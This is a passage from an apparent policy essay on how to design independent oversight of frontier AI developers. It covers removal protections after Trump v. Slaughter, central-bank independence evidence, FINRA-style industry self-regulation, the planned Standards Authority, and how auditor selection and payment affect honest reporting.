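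Disclosure alone may only document the problem. Chicago Booth reported that former SEC staff filed 789 notices over five years that they intended to represent companies before the agency, but these notices did not show how they had behaved while they worked there. Recusal also disrupts a small body more than a large one. If only two staff members know how to test for biological risks and one steps aside while discussing a job with a developer, the body loses half of that expertise until she decides whether to take the job.

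Rotation means changing who examines which developer, preferably by lot. It prevents evaluators from spending years with one company and companies from choosing friendly evaluators. Because everyone rotates, being moved doesn't imply wrongdoing. But evaluators take months to learn how a developer builds its models and where it keeps its records, and the body loses some of that knowledge with each move. It can lose less by moving one team member at a time.

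The bank study is evidence against rotating whole agencies. When state and federal supervisors stopped examining banks together and began taking turns, ratings became more generous, and the lenient supervisor partly undid the strict one's work. Two AI evaluators that alternated between releases would have the same weakness, and a developer could release its riskiest model when the more lenient evaluator was due. Having both test the same model at the same time and report separately would be safer, though more expensive.

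## Public agencies and political control

Cooling-off periods, higher pay, disclosure and rotation protect an evaluator from the firms she examines, but not from the politicians above her. An evaluator who doesn't want a job at a developer may still soften a finding if the president can fire her boss at will. American law has long offered two ways to organise a public regulator, and until June 2026 the choice between them largely determined how much a president could interfere.

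### Agencies and commissions

In a single-headed executive agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, the president nominates the head, the Senate confirms the nominee, and the president can fire the head for any reason. The head can act quickly, and it is clear who is responsible for mistakes. A multi-member commission, such as the NRC or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), decides by vote. This is slower, but no one member's view of acceptable risk decides the outcome, and members have to defend their views to colleagues who may disagree.

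Congress used four devices to keep presidents from running the commissions. Under staggered terms, members leave in different years, so a new president inherits many of his predecessors' choices. With five members serving seven years each, a president would normally fill about three seats in four years. The Federal Reserve has seven governors with fourteen-year terms, so he would fill only two. For-cause protection means an official may be removed only for stated faults, not for disagreement over policy. For the FTC, these were "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) describes a third device, a party limit, under which no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners can belong to the same party. Finally, some bodies are funded by fees or investments, so Congress can't threaten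 their budget every year.

The other devices depended heavily on for-cause protection. A seven-year term gives a member little protection if the president can end it at will. Under a party limit, the president can't fill every seat with allies, but he can still fire his opponents and leave their seats empty.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing either of any fault. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court because of a Supreme Court precedent involving the same agency. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices held that President Roosevelt could not fire an FTC commissioner without cause, since the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial"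 and not executive.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled that decision by a vote of 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. Roberts reasoned that the president needs subordinates to help execute the laws, and can answer for what they do only if he can fire them. He found the same view in the first Congress, which debated the president's power to fire officials in 1789 while creating the first departments, and in a 1926 case about a postmaster in Portland, Oregon.

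The FTC writes binding rules, judges alleged violations in-house and sues companies in federal court. Roberts considered each of these an exercise of executive power, because the agency carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. By that test, a president could also fire the leaders of any federal AI regulator that blocks, licenses or fines developers.

Roberts also argued that if officials use their power badly, voters should know whom to blame and whom to fire. He doubted that commissions had ever escaped politics, since an agency freed from the president tends to become more obedient to Congress.

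Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 decision to build the modern government. She wrote that some decisions should depend on judgment, expertise and the public good as well as on who is in office, and gave nuclear energy as her first example. She also thought the founders had disagreed about removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that she expected "chaos" in the lower courts because the majority had not explained what would happen to the many civil servants who also exercise some executive power.

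Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried that the president now controls all the commissions and their sweeping powers. Congress granted those powers perhaps because it believed that presidents couldn't direct the commissions. Gorsuch imagined that a business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but not also a new rule from another and a prosecution for a crime that a third had just created. Congress could take the powers back, but a president would probably veto the attempt. Frontier developers are unusually exposed to this kind of coordinated pressure because they need government contracts, export licences and permission to merge.

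The five members from the first section, with thresholds of 1%, 3%, 8%, 20% and 50%, show how much the removal power can change. Voting by simple majority, they restrict a model when its probability of danger is above 8%. If the president fires the two most cautious members and leaves their seats empty, the remaining three restrict it only when that probability is above 20%. This more than doubles the risk that the body accepts, even though the statute, the evidence and the remaining members' views are the same.

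### The Federal Reserve exception

In August 2025 Trump also tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an accusation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the central bank's 111 years. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as the FTC case, five Supreme Court justices voted to leave her in office while her lawsuit continues. They did not decide whether she had committed fraud or whether that would justify removing her.

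Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, held that courts may check whether a president really has cause to remove a governor. He also held that cause sets a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The governor must also learn what the evidence is and have a chance to answer it. Otherwise any misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would have this in mind when deciding how to vote.

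That reasoning would also apply to an official deciding whether to block a popular AI model. But Roberts based the constitutional exception on history. He considered the Federal Reserve a descendant of the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, and its successor, both of which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the day's two decisions. Sotomayor, though she voted to protect Cook, asked in the FTC case why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get an exception.

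The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes *Cook* as the only exception so far and suggests that courts will look for founding-era parallels before allowing others. An AI regulator has no obvious parallel, and neither does the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has regulated reactors since 1975. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) lists the commission among the agencies whose protections against removal may now be vulnerable. Trump had already fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

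### What Congress can still build

| Device | Position after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| For-cause protection | Invalid for the FTC and probably for any body that enforces law against private parties; valid for the Federal Reserve |
| Staggered terms | Still lawful, but a president can end a term early |
| Party limits | Not decided; a president can leave the other party's seats empty |
| Separate funding | Still lawful, but protects against Congress more than against the president |
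| Senate confirmation | Unchanged |
| Quorums and supermajority votes | Available, at the cost of speed |

Separate funding protects an agency from political control less than it appears to. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of from annual votes in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that he needed no money for the next quarter.

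The president can fire an AI commissioner but would need the Senate's consent to appoint a replacement, which still gives a commission an advantage over an executive agency. When the head of an executive agency leaves, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 usually lets the president install an acting replacement for months without a Senate vote. The Act exempts members of independent multi-member boards.

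The Congressional Research Service suggests building on this with a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present before a commission can act. If a five-member commission needed four, a president who fired two members would leave it unable to act until the Senate confirmed a new one. Congress could also require a supermajority, so that the president's party would need at least one vote from the other side.

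Either device can make the body more or less cautious, depending on what happens when it can't act. If four of the five members above must agree before the body can restrict a model, it restricts only when the probability of danger exceeds 20%. If four must agree before it can release one, it releases only when the probability is below 3%. A legislature that wants a commission to be hard to capture therefore also has to decide whether a deadlock should err towards releasing a dangerous model or restricting a safe one.

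Congress may have more freedom if the body only investigates and reports. Roberts noted that gathering information can be part of helping Congress do its own work, not executive power, and that Congress may set up independent agencies for that purpose. The Government Accountability Office already works this way. Its head serves a fifteen-year term and can't be fired by the president. An AI evaluator set up like the GAO could test systems and publish its findings, but it couldn't stop a release. It is less clear whether it could force a developer to hand over a model.

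### The case for independence

The best argument for insulating a regulator is that politicians have trouble keeping promises. Suppose a government announces that it will restrict any model with more than a 5% chance of being unacceptably dangerous, which implies that it considers a wrongful release 19 times as bad as a wrongful restriction. A developer then finishes a model with a 10% chance. Customers are already waiting for it, and the company has promised jobs in a swing state. The minister now finds a wrongful restriction four times as bad as she expected, so her threshold rises to 4/(4 + 19), or about 17%, and she approves the model.

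That may be reasonable on its own. But a developer who expects it has no reason to pay for the safeguards that would have brought the risk below 5%. The public ends up with a 10% risk because nobody believed the threat. An official whose job doesn't depend on those customers is more likely to carry out the threat.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and economists soon applied it to inflation. A government that has promised stable prices can get a short boom by printing money. Workers and firms learn to expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the boom. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does and letting that person set policy without political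 interference.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found evidence for this in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They compared sixteen rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Prices rose by about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks were the most independent, and by about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, whose banks were among the least independent. Growth and unemployment were no worse where banks were independent.

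A comparison of sixteen countries can't establish that central bank independence caused the difference in inflation. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that a financial industry opposed to inflation can produce both low inflation and an independent central bank. Germans also remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s, and might have punished any government that let inflation get out of control, whether or not the law made the central bank independent.

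Laws are a poor measure of independence, too. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central-bank laws of 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where governors lost their jobs more often. The causation could run the other way, since governments may fire governors because prices are rising. But the finding suggests that designers should pay more attention to how often officials lose their jobs than to their legal protections.

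Studies that follow one country over time are more convincing. Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997. In *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?* (2010), Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson compared bond prices before and after the change. Investors had been revising their long-run inflation expectations whenever economic news came out, and after the change they mostly stopped. A new government had taken office the same week, so independence may not explain the whole effect, but the timing is hard to explain by national culture, which changes slowly.

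Central-bank independence probably helps a government keep a promise about inflation, but the performance of an AI regulator is harder to judge, which weakens the comparison. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so the public can see when an independent central bank is failing. An AI regulator that tolerates too much catastrophic risk may look successful for years, and so may one that is far too strict.

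### Choosing a standard and applying it

The case against independence is that some of these decisions are moral ones. If commissioners decide that a 1% chance of mass death is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research, voters who disagree cannot remove them. The central-bank evidence doesn't answer this objection, because it rests on the assumption that inflation was too high. Rogoff's remedy, appointing someone more cautious than the public, has the same difficulty. It makes sense if everybody agrees that politicians will be too lax, but people disagree about whether they will be too lax on AI.

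In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished goal independence, which lets a bank choose its own goals, from instrument independence, which lets it choose only how to pursue them. The Bank of England has instrument independence. The chancellor, an elected minister, sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the bank's committee sets interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the governor must write the chancellor an open letter explaining why.

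In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes a general test for delegation. A legislature should hand a task to an independent agency only if it can state the goal clearly, society's preferences are fairly settled, politicians have trouble sticking to their promises, and the agency won't have to make big choices about values or about who gains and loses. A commission that chose the acceptable level of AI risk would fail most of these conditions, while one that applied a level set by Congress would come much closer to meeting them.

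Choosing a standard means choosing among values, which an election can legitimately settle, and people make that choice before they know which companies will benefit. Officials who apply the standard know the company's name, who its donors are and where its data centres are. A minister who relaxes the rule for one favoured developer changes the standard without telling anyone. Consistency also matters more when officials apply a standard than when people choose it, because a 5% limit no longer works as a limit if it means 5% for one company and 17% for another.

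Applying a standard still involves some value judgments, as it did with embryos and air pollution, but the legislature can correct those judgments by revising the standard for everyone.

British law also has a reasonable safeguard against an independent body making a disastrous mistake. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can give the Bank of England directions on interest rates, but only through an order laid before Parliament, which lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it. A similar power over AI releases would let elected politicians overrule the experts as long as they did it in public. American designers can no longer ensure this, because a president who dislikes an AI commission's decision can privately threaten to fire its members. They can still require a recorded vote and a published finding on each model, so that the president at least can't reverse a finding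 unnoticed.

### Proposals for an American AI agency

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, has proposed the design closest to a traditional commission. He described it in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026), a set of sixteen short notes published in September that he called preliminary and incomplete. He would have five members, including a chair, because a group at the top deliberates more and brings in more perspectives. In principle he would make the commission independent to reduce political pressure, but he thinks Congress probably no longer has the power to do so.

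He suggests that the president could publicly promise to remove members only for cause. No court would enforce the promise, but similar customs have worked. Gorsuch pointed out that the law creating the Securities and Exchange Commission never protected its members, yet in practice presidents had treated them as protected. However, Trump has fired dozens of officials whom statutes did protect, and one president's promise wouldn't bind the next.

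Several of Sunstein's other notes affect how the members would argue:

- Within 90 days the commission might have to report on AI's risks, possibly in a classified and a public version. Members would have to discuss the dangers in general before they faced a decision about a particular company.
- It would investigate, and could require periodic reports from developers, so its members wouldn't depend on what companies volunteered.
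- It might have to consult the secretaries of defense and state and the White House budget director in certain cases. This brings in knowledge that commissioners lack, but it also gives the president's closest advisers a regular way to lean on them.
- Its rules would go through public comment and judicial review, and would generally have to take account of costs and benefits, which Congress would spell out "in a sentence or two".
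- It could issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably with judicial review. A future Fable 5 order would then come from five people under a statute written for the purpose.

Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should pay for it. He doesn't say how long members would serve, how many votes they would need or whether both parties would have seats. The largest gap concerns values, because a sentence or two on costs and benefits won't establish how many times worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful restriction. The commissioners would therefore end up choosing the standard as well as applying it.

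Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an AI agency modeled on aviation regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, is part of the Department of Transportation and has a single administrator with a five-year term. But Michael Whitaker, the last administrator under President Biden, left after about fifteen months, on the day Trump returned to office. A separate five-member board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but can't write rules. That split would suit AI fairly well, because a single administrator could suspend a model quickly, and a board that had no part in approving the model could later examine whether the administrator had been too lenient.

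Other public designs include the American AI Security Act and Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal for a charter authority. An agency that can grant and revoke developers' charters applies the law to private parties, so after *Slaughter* the president could almost certainly fire its leaders, whatever terms Congress gave them.

None of the three proposals for a dedicated regulator that Hashim and colleagues counted had become law by December 2026. Any bill the outgoing Congress doesn't pass lapses on January 3, 2027, and must be reintroduced. The November midterms changed the membership of Congress, but Trump is still president and has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, even though some of the industry's leaders asked for it. Unless he changes his mind, a bill would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his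 veto, and therefore many votes from his own party.

### How exposed the existing bodies are

The governments that already test or regulate frontier models have mostly put this work inside ministries.

| Body | Where it sits | Who can redirect it | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | the Commission | the Commission can fine developers or restrict models |
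| UK AI Security Institute | science and technology department | the secretary of state | none |
| US evaluator (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Commerce Department | the commerce secretary | none |
| White House task force | White House | the president | none announced |

The EU AI Office is the best protected from national politicians. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and the European Parliament can remove the Commission only as a whole, by a two-thirds vote. But the office is a department of the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. A commissioner could spare an American developer during a tariff dispute without breaking any rule about independence.

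Britain's AI institute has no statute of its own. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He was deciding which harms count, and he did so without a vote in Parliament. The institute's scientists could still estimate probabilities honestly, but he had changed which dangers they would assess.

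The American evaluator has had a similar history. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, replaced "Safety" in its name with "Standards and Innovation". On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and the center's name now follows that usage. Lutnick's department also issued and withdrew the Fable 5 order, so the center's testers work for an official whose decisions their results might discredit.

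The president's orders can change even faster. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that in late May 2026 the White House abruptly postponed a signing to which it had invited AI executives, then issued a nearly identical order on June 2. The order set up a framework for "voluntary" federal oversight. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* assigned the work on deploying frontier models securely to the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security, all of whom the president can dismiss at any time.

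On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that it answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael from the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Ferguson's membership would have been unusual when the FTC was independent, but since *Slaughter* its chair has been subordinate to the president.

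Trump announced the group in a social media post without indicating what authority it would have, according to El Cronista. Nothing released by then gave it a part in enforcing the voluntary accord that six companies had signed the week before. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. If the count began with the announcement, the deadline is about February 1, 2027.

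Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. He told the Wall Street Journal that financial regulators had developed their risk models with the industry, and that his group would look at existing law and at what Congress could do. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that he also said "the risk of not being first is high". Someone who believes this will tolerate more danger before restricting an American model. He may be right, but every named member of his group works for the same president, so a colleague who wanted to restrict models at a much lower level of danger would be arguing with her own employer.

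## Industry-funded regulators, paid auditors and company boards

A president can fire the head of an agency but not the governor of a private organisation. Some people who want AI oversight to survive a hostile administration would therefore give part of it to private organisations. The trouble is that private overseers usually get their money from the companies they oversee.

### How FINRA works

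Most proposals for a private AI regulator copy FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American securities brokers. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join, and about 3,200 belong. A broker that FINRA expels can't do business with the public, so members have to take its rules seriously. Members also fund FINRA, through fees on their revenue, trades and registered staff. Thomas notes that its board has ten industry governors and twelve public ones. The public governors have no material business tie to the firms FINRA regulates.

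Suppose FINRA wants a stricter rule on how brokers protect customers' data. Its staff draft the rule, committees of members comment, and the board votes. FINRA then files the rule with its supervising agency, the SEC, which publishes it, collects comments, and approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change or delete FINRA's rules on its own authority, but seldom does.

FINRA's examiners inspect member firms and bring charges when they find violations. Most firms settle. A firm that contests the charges goes before a hearing panel, which usually includes two people from the industry, and can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

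The Constitution probably requires the SEC to oversee FINRA. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine, a broker, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body can't put a firm out of business without a government agency's review.

### What FINRA has achieved

FINRA's supporters can point to its reach. In 2011 the SEC examined about 8% of the investment advisers it supervises directly, while the SEC and FINRA together examined more than half of all brokers. Members' fees paid for many of those extra inspections, which Congress probably would not have funded.

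It is less clear how much the inspections achieve. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit more. Roughly half of the advisers caught in misconduct lost their jobs. FINRA had the power to bar them from the industry, but 44% of them found another job in it within a year.

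The public record is also incomplete, because brokers can ask to have customers' complaints erased through FINRA's arbitration system. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) that brokers who succeeded in this were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to get into trouble again, so arbitrators had been erasing useful warnings. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023.

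Neither study shows that a government agency would have done better. The SEC, like FINRA, missed Bernard Madoff's fraud for years. FINRA at least publishes the records that let outsiders count its failures.

In the early 1990s, FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), failed to police the Nasdaq dealers it was responsible for overseeing. Dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded stocks for *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) and found that dealers in 70 of them almost never used one-eighth, three-eighths, five-eighths or seven-eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents, and customers paid the difference. Dealers had harassed colleagues who offered better prices, and the NASD had done little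 about it.

Two academics exposed the practice, and the Justice Department and the SEC ended it. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, made it promise to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years, and required it to give outsiders at least half the seats on its board. A self-regulator has good reason to punish one member who cheats the others, but much less reason to stop a practice that benefits nearly all of them. An example in AI would be a standard test that every developer knows is too easy.

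### AI versions with a supervisor

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body in July 2026 that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. He suggested making it either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Several other people had similar ideas that summer.

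| Proposal | Supervisor | What its backers have specified |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | federal government | industry funding, eminent scientists on the board, rules that also cover foreign models |
| Google's version, "FARO" | federal government | FINRA's structure, with countries eventually accepting each other's approvals |
| Treasury plan, as Bloomberg reported it | SEC | an independent regulator modelled on FINRA |
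| Thomas's design | the government's AI evaluator, rebuilt as a supervising agency | board, elections, rulemaking, enforcement, pay and funding |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | none | standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |

Thomas's proposal is by far the most detailed. Membership would be compulsory for any developer whose model took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, ten times the European threshold. The supervisor would set and update the membership threshold, because existing members might otherwise set it to suit themselves. Developers would elect the industry governors, and there would be two or three more independent governors than industry governors. A candidate for an independent seat would need support from a majority of each group. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

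The supervisor could ask the organisation for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas thinks this threat would keep the organisation working, because without it the organisation would do best to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. Examiners would audit training as well as finished models, including those a developer uses only internally. The organisation would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and leave suspensions and large fines to the supervisor.

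He budgets about $1 million a year for each engineer. The money would come from a charge, within limits set by statute, on companies that sell computing power, so no single developer could threaten the budget. If those sales came to $200 billion a year, a charge of 0.1% would raise $200 million, enough to pay for 200 engineers and twenty times the American evaluator's present allocation.

Thomas argues that a private board would also restore some of the independence that public commissions lost in *Slaughter*. He is only partly right, because his design protects findings on individual models better than it protects the standards used to judge them. The president couldn't fire a governor who found a model unsafe, but he could fire the head of the supervising agency, which would approve every rule, hear appeals and be able to veto new governors. A president who wanted lax rules could get them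 by having the agency reject strict ones.

Thomas also expects developers to support enforcement because each wants its rivals inspected. But the Nasdaq dealers were rivals too, and there were far more of them than there are frontier developers.

### The Standards Authority without one

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order would have created a public-private regulator, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new AI regulation, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting.

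OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that work on a standards body was under way, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Most other details come from unnamed sources. The body, called the Standards Authority, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify what the companies' existing safety promises require, and certify auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it would test models itself. They had discussed Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, for leading roles, but hadn't yet approached everyone on their list. They hoped to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and no launch had been confirmed by early December.

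Without a supervisor or a statute, the authority would lack most of what makes FINRA work:

- Nobody has to join. The planners don't expect to evaluate Meta or most open-weight developers at first, and Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination altogether.
- A developer that dislikes a ruling can leave and keep selling its models.
- No agency can demand a stricter rule, reject a weak one or hear an appeal from someone the authority has treated unfairly.
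- Competition law still applies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

The members might also choose the wrong threshold in good faith. Suppose the public considers a wrongful release 99 times as bad as a wrongful restriction, so its threshold for restricting a model is a 1% probability of danger. A developer bears the whole cost of a wrongful restriction in lost sales. If it would bear only a tenth of the damage from a disaster, its ratio is 9.9 to 1 and its threshold is 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. At a 5% probability of danger, members using the developer's threshold could all honestly vote to release a model that the public would want restricted.

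After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical manufacturers adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, which had no outside checks and no real penalties in its early years. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical firms in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Members didn't reduce their pollution any faster than the other firms, and by some measures they reduced it more slowly. King and Lenox suspected that poor performers had joined to help their reputations.

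Nuclear operators did much better. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argued that it brought real improvements because every operator knew that one more accident anywhere could close the whole industry. Frontier developers may feel the same way, which is the best reason to hope that the Standards Authority would be strict. But the institute could also rely on the NRC, which could shut a plant that ignored the institute's advice, and Rees thought this mattered a great deal.

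Opponents of the big developers worry instead that regulation could favour those companies over smaller rivals. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said that rules of the kind Anthropic wants impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" and makers of small custom models can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes that many of the developers' fears are sincere. He also told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that these companies are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals. A body run by three developers might therefore be too lenient with its founders' models and too strict with everyone else's. A supervisor could correct both faults only if it had not been captured too.

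### Why auditors please their clients

Many of these plans rely on outside auditors, who have their own conflict of interest because the company being audited chooses them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If it honestly reports that a safeguard has failed, it might lose the contract and $5 million in profit. If a false report has a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed $50 million to make lying unprofitable. Doubling the chance of discovery halves the required penalty to $25 million. If someone other than the developer assigns auditors by lot, an honest report doesn't affect the auditor's chance of getting the next contract, and even a small penalty is enough.

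Auditors also care about their reputations, but a reputation for leniency attracts careless clients. Auditors rarely calculate this deliberately, and are more likely to give a client the benefit of the doubt on one interpretation after another.

### The Gujarat experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The team worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories for two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The rest got a new one with several changes:

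1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particulates, the fine dust in their smoke, when 59% did. A suspicious number of readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. The state later adopted random assignment of auditors.

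This is unusually good evidence, because factories were chosen at random for the new system and engineers measured the true values. But we can't tell which change mattered most, because most of them were introduced together. A legislature that adopted only the random assignment of auditors might not get the same results.

The auditors in the experiment also had an easy question to answer, because the law already limited particulates and anyone with the right probe could measure them. An auditor who reports how often a jailbreak works is in much the same position, because a second team can repeat the attacks on the same version of the model. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer's safety plan is "adequate", and paying them from a central fund won't resolve that.

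### Audit rules for frontier AI

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump, committing each company to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of directors receive the reports. The auditor's task, as quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, is to assess whether the company's controls "are operating as intended". Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a weak safeguard works as planned.

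Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Two California bills deal with auditors more directly. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have made AI auditors register with the state, let the public report their misconduct, and stopped them from taking a job with a company within a year of auditing it.

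| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | factory | factory | nobody routinely |
| Gujarat, experiment | a lottery | central fund | engineers who repeat a sample of readings |
| White House Accord | developer | developer | nobody named |
| SB 813, as introduced | developer | developer | attorney general, who can withdraw the licence |
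| AB 1405, 2025 version | developer | developer | the state, after complaints |

None of the three AI arrangements removes the client's power to choose who audits or certifies it. SB 813 might have worsened the conflict of interest, because a certificate that protects a developer in court is worth more than a plain report, and developers could have chosen the most lenient certifier. AB 1405's cooling-off period covers the auditor's next job but not the incentive to win next year's contract. The same questions apply to Illinois's SB 315 and any later audit law: who picks the auditor, who pays, who repeats the tests, and what happens to an auditor whose results don't hold up.

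A lottery also needs enough competent auditors to draw from. If there were only two firms, each developer would soon know both well. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditing methods are changing more slowly than the models. A qualified pool may therefore take years to form. Central payment and repeated tests don't need a large pool and could start sooner.

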